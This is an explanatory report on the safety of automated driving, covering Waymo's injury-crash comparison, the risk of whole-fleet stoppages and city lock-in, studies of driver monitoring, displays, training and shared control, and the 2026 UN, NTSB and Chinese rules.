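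Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on the human crash rate it chose. That rate must reflect the same kinds of streets and allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report. But the 82% reduction is large enough that even if the true human rate were only half the rate Waymo used, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

Some outside experts agree that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that data show this, though he added that the vehicles often fail to understand context. He was interpreting existing evidence rather than making a separate calculation. Waymo commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025, but the audit examined training and procedures, so it cannot confirm the crash figures.

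The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would produce two or three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

A driverless fleet can have a low crash rate and still be at risk of large shared failures, because crash rates do not include other problems, such as a car stopping at a junction and delaying an ambulance. Stopping in uncertain situations may prevent collisions on most days, but it may also block streets when hundreds of cars do it at once.

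In the example of 1,000 cars, suppose human drivers doing the same work would have 100 injury crashes a year. An 82% reduction would prevent 82 of them. The shared fault occurs about 0.88 times a year, so each occurrence would have to do as much harm as about 94 injury crashes to cancel the benefit. An hour's disruption on a quiet afternoon would do far less harm than that. A stoppage that kept ambulances from reaching people after an earthquake might do that much, and the earthquake could cause the stoppage.

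A city becomes more exposed to fleet failures as the fleet provides more of its transport. The following table applies the 82% reduction to taxi and ride-hailing trips. It assumes that crashes fall in proportion to the distance robotaxis drive and that all the robotaxis can fail together.

| Share of trips by robotaxi | Reduction in injury crashes | Capacity lost if the fleet stops |
|---|---|---|
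| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 80% | 66% | 80% |

Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver, wants California to limit driverless cars to 5% of ride-hailing vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The cap would keep many human drivers in work and limit the effect of a fleet failure. If Waymo's figures are right, it would also prevent most of the possible reduction in injuries.

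### How a city could become locked in

A city would become locked in to robotaxis in stages. If robotaxis become cheaper than human-driven taxis, taxi drivers lose income and leave. Because rides are easy to find, fewer young people get a licence and some adults let their driving skills lapse. Bus operators lose passengers and cut routes. Each change makes robotaxis more necessary, which encourages the next. Reversing course becomes slow because the city would have to recruit and license thousands of drivers.

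Lock-in would also weaken regulators. California could bar Waymo from motorways without stranding many people, because travellers had other cars, human drivers and public transport. If robotaxis made 80% of taxi trips and the alternatives had shrunk, the same order could leave people unable to reach work or hospital. Officials might then tolerate a fault they would act on today.

So far, the documented harm from fleet stoppages has come mainly from cars blocking the way, rather than from a shortage of transport. Waymo's fleet is still too small for its loss to leave a city short of transport. In February 2026, Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas, an average of fewer than 10,000 a day in each.

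Ride-hailing drivers rallied over job losses and safety outside San Francisco's March hearing. Their protest shows that they fear displacement, but it doesn't show how many have lost work. To test the forecast, researchers could track active drivers, their earnings, new licences and bus services in cities with robotaxis and similar cities without them. They would need to separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes, such as remote work and cuts to public budgets.

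Some officials and academics want planning to start before people depend on driverless fleets. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended in late 2024 that the US transport department analyse how a loss of driving skill or labour would affect evacuations. Smith and Matt Wansley have also called for emergency plans that account for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and mass dependence on automated vehicles.

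Competition between fleets would only partly reduce the risk. If two companies with separate software each carried 40% of a city's taxi trips, a software fault at one would remove 40% of capacity instead of 80%. A power cut or an outage on a shared mobile network could still stop both fleets at once.

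## Tests of remedies and the rules built on them

Engineers have tried alarms, displays, training and shared steering to help drivers who stop watching the road. Most of these remedies improve what they act on directly, such as drivers' responses to warnings or their quiz scores. Few researchers have tested whether the remedies prevent crashes, so regulators are writing rules based largely on reasoning and crash investigations.

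### Monitoring and lockouts

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to a driver monitoring system. They followed 14 drivers new to Level 2 who used a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month.

The car estimated the driver's attention from the turning force on the steering wheel and gave warnings in stages. It first showed a small icon and a flashing blue light for up to about 15 seconds. The icon then turned red and the car began sounding short tones. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip.

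| Estimated alerts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers seem to have learned the timing of the warnings. By the fourth week, they rarely let a warning escalate, but they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner once the warning ended. They also spent more time around first-stage alerts looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

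It is unclear whether this made them safer. A driver spent about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles under some kind of warning in the first week and about 1,040 in the fourth, by a rough calculation from the study's estimates. Long warnings became rarer, but the time spent under short ones increased by more than enough to offset this. Short lapses can be deadly, as the San Antonio crash showed.

The first-stage alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before the alert and 56% of the time while it lasted. Their time looking at the car's screen, where the alert appeared, rose from 12% to 32%.

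The wheel sensor was also a crude measure. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in about half of the first-stage alerts for which the video showed their hands. They sometimes silenced an alert with a knee or another body part.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Twelve of the 16 involved the same driver, so the decline is weak evidence about people in general. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout, perhaps because they had not understood the message.

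The study had no comparison group with different safeguards, so some of the changes may have come from drivers getting used to the car. It also examined behaviour only around alerts and would have missed lapses too short to trigger one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation would give drivers less opportunity to become distracted, but they have not tested this.

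Insurers are already pressing manufacturers to improve. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands to earn a good rating. The Tesla in this study did not monitor both. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many vehicles failed to check adequately whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too gently. These ratings assess a system's design and do not measure how often cars using it crash.

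### Displays and vibration cues

Monitoring can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it cannot alert her when the car has missed a hazard. Wang and colleagues tested whether information projected onto the driver's view of the road could help with this in their simulated silent failures. One group saw a box around each object the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In a failure, the hazard had no box around it or was in the planned path.

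Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a questionnaire where the average was 5.2. Showing the planned path, with or without the boxes, increased trust. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, which they did in about 85% of the failures. Darkness and hidden hazards had much larger effects.

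Drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over, and Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just reacted in time may have rated it higher for that reason.

With 12 people per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could also have missed a useful one. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, and the researchers counted this as a success if it happened during the failure. They did not test whether the driver would have avoided the hazard.

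The increase in trust may also be undesirable. In the Volvo test-track experiments, the drivers who waited too long to act were those who trusted the car most. A display that makes a car seem competent most of the time could encourage the same mistake, unless drivers reliably notice when a box is missing.

Vibration can inform drivers who are looking at something else. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University, Pandey (2021) had people play the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car. Some felt vibration patterns that stood for different road and traffic situations. This group answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the cues, looked up less often, and did about as well at the game.

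This might suit Level 3 but would be a poor fit for Level 2, where looking up less often is the problem. Pandey measured awareness and glances, not takeovers, so the thesis does not show that the cues improve driving after a handover. The cues also could not reveal a hazard the car failed to detect.

### Training

Better information before the drive might help people anticipate what the car will miss. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36 middle-aged and older people who were new to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping to three kinds of training. One group read extracts from owner's manuals, another read an illustrated summary on a tablet, and the third practised eight difficult situations in a simulator, such as a stationary vehicle ahead or a lane closed by cones.

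All three groups knew more after training. The manual group's true-or-false scores were 28 percentage points above their starting level immediately after training and 25 points above it about a week later. On multiple-choice questions, the summary group's immediate gain was 18 points larger than the manual group's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant a week later. Simulator practice gave no clear advantage over the manual, and its immediate gain on true-or-false questions was 17 points smaller.

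Participants then drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways, with an experimenter beside them. The summary group switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues treat this as safer engagement, but drivers may switch a system on often either because they turn it off whenever conditions worsen or because they are eager to use it.

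The experiment did not measure whether people noticed hazards or took over in time. It also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating the quiz. In the Volvo experiments, drivers crashed even after the researchers had told them that the car might not handle objects in the lane, which is a reason to doubt that training of this kind prevents crashes.

What training emphasises may matter as much as its format. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which accurate training that stressed a system's capabilities still made people overconfident. They also cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers tended to forget limitations they had never encountered. Drivers may therefore forget a single lesson at the dealership just as they become comfortable with the car.

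### Assistance that preserves skill

Training in what a system can do does not keep a driver in practice at driving. One way to do that is to give less help when the driver has most to learn. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed an algorithm that does this while the person and the computer share the controls. For each situation, it estimates:

learnability = expected performance with help − expected performance without help

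If a situation is very easy or far too hard, help makes little difference and learnability is low. The algorithm steers the learner towards situations with higher learnability, while also trying to complete the task well. It then reduces its own influence:

share of control = usual share × (1 − learnability)

where learnability is scaled from 0 to 1. If the computer usually has 80% of the control and learnability is 0.75, its share falls to 20%.

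The researchers tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in two simulated tasks. Thirty drove laps of a racetrack and 30 practised parallel parking. In each task, a third practised with the new method, a third with ordinary blended assistance and a third alone. Everyone then drove without help.

The largest difference appeared when participants parked from an angle they had not practised. People trained with the new method improved more than seven times as much as those trained with ordinary assistance, though a ratio like this can look impressive when the comparison group has barely improved. The differences were weaker from the familiar angle.

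On the racetrack, the new method improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary assistance did. People who practised without assistance improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as people using the new method. The method was therefore a compromise between learning and safety. In parking practice, ordinary assistance was even safer than the new method.

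The experiment took about an hour and tested people while they were learning a skill. It did not test whether experienced drivers keep their skills through years of automation, and Srivastava and colleagues list long-term retention as a question for future work. Guiding a learner into a harder corner makes sense on a simulated racetrack, but a car on a public road should not seek out difficult situations so that its driver can practise.

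### Shared or traded control

The racing algorithm is a form of shared control, in which the driver and the system steer at the same time. Most cars use traded control, in which one steers while the other waits or watches. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink set out a debate between two of them that began in their lectures at Delft University of Technology.

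David Abbink argues for shared control wherever the driver remains responsible. The system applies gentle forces to the steering wheel, which the driver can follow or resist without switching the system off. She feels what the car is about to do, keeps her hands active and can correct a mistake at once.

His strongest evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control with it stayed in their lane, while all those with traded control went off the road.

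Joost de Winter replies that shared control keeps the human errors that automation could remove. In one simulator study, drivers using shared control reduced their average distance from the centre of a narrow lane only from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, and they drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. When the driver and the system disagree about a lane change, they push the wheel in opposite directions, which may annoy drivers into switching the system off.

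De Winter's best argument uses a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on steering around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. The expected number of collisions per 1,000 emergencies is then:

| Who steers | Collisions |
|---|---|
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
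| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

By his calculation, automation alone would still cause fewer crashes if it failed in a quarter of emergencies.

The two experiments are compatible because Flemisch and colleagues measured what happens after automation has failed, while De Winter's calculation also counts the emergencies that automation handles well. Abbink objects that emergency systems do not belong in the comparison, because they act only when a human would be too slow and nobody relies on them enough to stop paying attention. De Winter sees this as excluding an inconvenient counterexample. But a system that steers for an hour gives a driver far more time to become inattentive than one that acts for a second, so the emergency figures are weak evidence about motorway assistants.

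Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, proposes that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits a motorway where the car can give plenty of warning. Shared control suits places where the system's limits are hard to predict and the driver may have to correct it at any moment. This is plausible, but the curves the researchers drew to illustrate it are hypothetical.

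Petermeijer also notes little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers attentive. In the Volvo experiments, making drivers hold the wheel did not detectably reduce crashes, although those cars did not use the kind of steering Abbink recommends. A fair test would run the same automation with both kinds of control on real roads for months, then stage an unexpected failure on a track.

### Removing the human fallback

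Both sides of the Delft debate consider a car that needs no human help desirable, and some people want manufacturers to skip Level 3 and go straight to building one. De Winter draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's argument that people can be too slow and unreliable to serve as a backup. High-speed trains and nuclear power plants already exclude their operators from control in some critical situations.

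Removing the human driver as a fallback eliminates failed handovers within the car's operational design domain. Waymo's own crash figures are the best available evidence that this can work in city traffic, but they do not show that a private car could do the same everywhere its owner wants to go.

Manufacturers can also stop relying on the driver as the fallback for a single task, as with automatic emergency braking, which does not wait for the driver to agree. Emergency braking is easier to automate than general driving because the car only has to recognise that a crash is imminent and that braking is the right response. However, the BlueCruise crashes showed that the system may not respond to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at motorway speed.

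### Binding rules and proposals

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules also cover Level 3. Mondaq explains that the forum adopted them in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries that approve cars before sale under a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no force there until it becomes national law.

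The rules set few fixed performance figures. A manufacturer must use simulations, track tests and real driving to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The car must manage handovers, reach a safe state when necessary and record data about its operation. The manufacturer must report serious events and submit safety data every year.

This approach can cover hazards that no fixed test would include, but it relies heavily on regulators' ability to judge the evidence. The rules are too new to show whether they prevent crashes. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, says the rules should mark the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

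On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment to strengthen the handover provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the user is not suitably engaged when the time for a handover runs out, the car would have to cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe stop. This would help drivers like those in the RAC Foundation study who were still looking elsewhere when control passed to them.

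UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems. In 2024 the chair of the responsible working party said the new driver-assistance rules would take effect that September, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Regulation No. 171 requires cars to monitor the driver and escalate their warnings, which fits the evidence that warnings change behaviour. The Tesla study suggests that drivers will also learn how much inattention such a system tolerates.

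China is introducing mandatory standards for Level 2 from January 2027 and for Levels 3 and 4 from July 2027. Its proposed liability law is still a draft. Making manufacturers pay for crashes could improve safety by giving them more reason to prevent crashes. But holding Level 2 drivers liable does not improve their ability to monitor a system that rarely fails.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement for Level 2 driver monitoring. After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026) sent recommendations to the transport department, NHTSA and Ford. The recommendations are not binding, but they address specific weaknesses the investigation found.

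| Failure | Binding rules, where in force | Recommendations and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 driver stops watching | UN Regulation No. 171 | NTSB: warn about repeated short glances and detect a phone held in the line of sight |
| The car does not brake for a hazard | UN Regulation No. 185, for Levels 3 to 5 | NTSB: require emergency braking to be on and set speed limits that match what a Level 2 system can handle |
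| The driver does not take over | UN Regulations Nos. 157 and 185, for Level 3 | GlobalAutoRegs: safe stop if the user is not engaged in time |
| Investigators cannot tell what the automation was doing | UN Regulation No. 185, for Levels 3 to 5 | NTSB: record Level 2 data and notify manufacturers of crashes automatically |

The NTSB also repeated its call for new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Such a system could have stopped the Philadelphia driver whether or not automation was available. California's new law is meant to deal with robotaxi fleets that block streets, a problem none of these measures addresses.

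The evidence for the rules on monitoring is incomplete, because studies show that people respond to alerts but not that cars with stricter monitoring crash less. The safety benefit of the assistance is also in doubt. IIHS president David Harkey considers Level 2 a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats. If he is right, a safeguard that leads some people to stop using the system would reduce safety only slightly.

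Better crash data could settle some of this, but US regulators have been slow to require it. In 2017, NTSB recommended that manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with automation on. In 2026, it classified the response as unacceptable, closed the recommendation, and replaced it with the new ones on recording and notification. The replacements do not mention mileage, so researchers still could not calculate crash rates even if NHTSA adopted them all.
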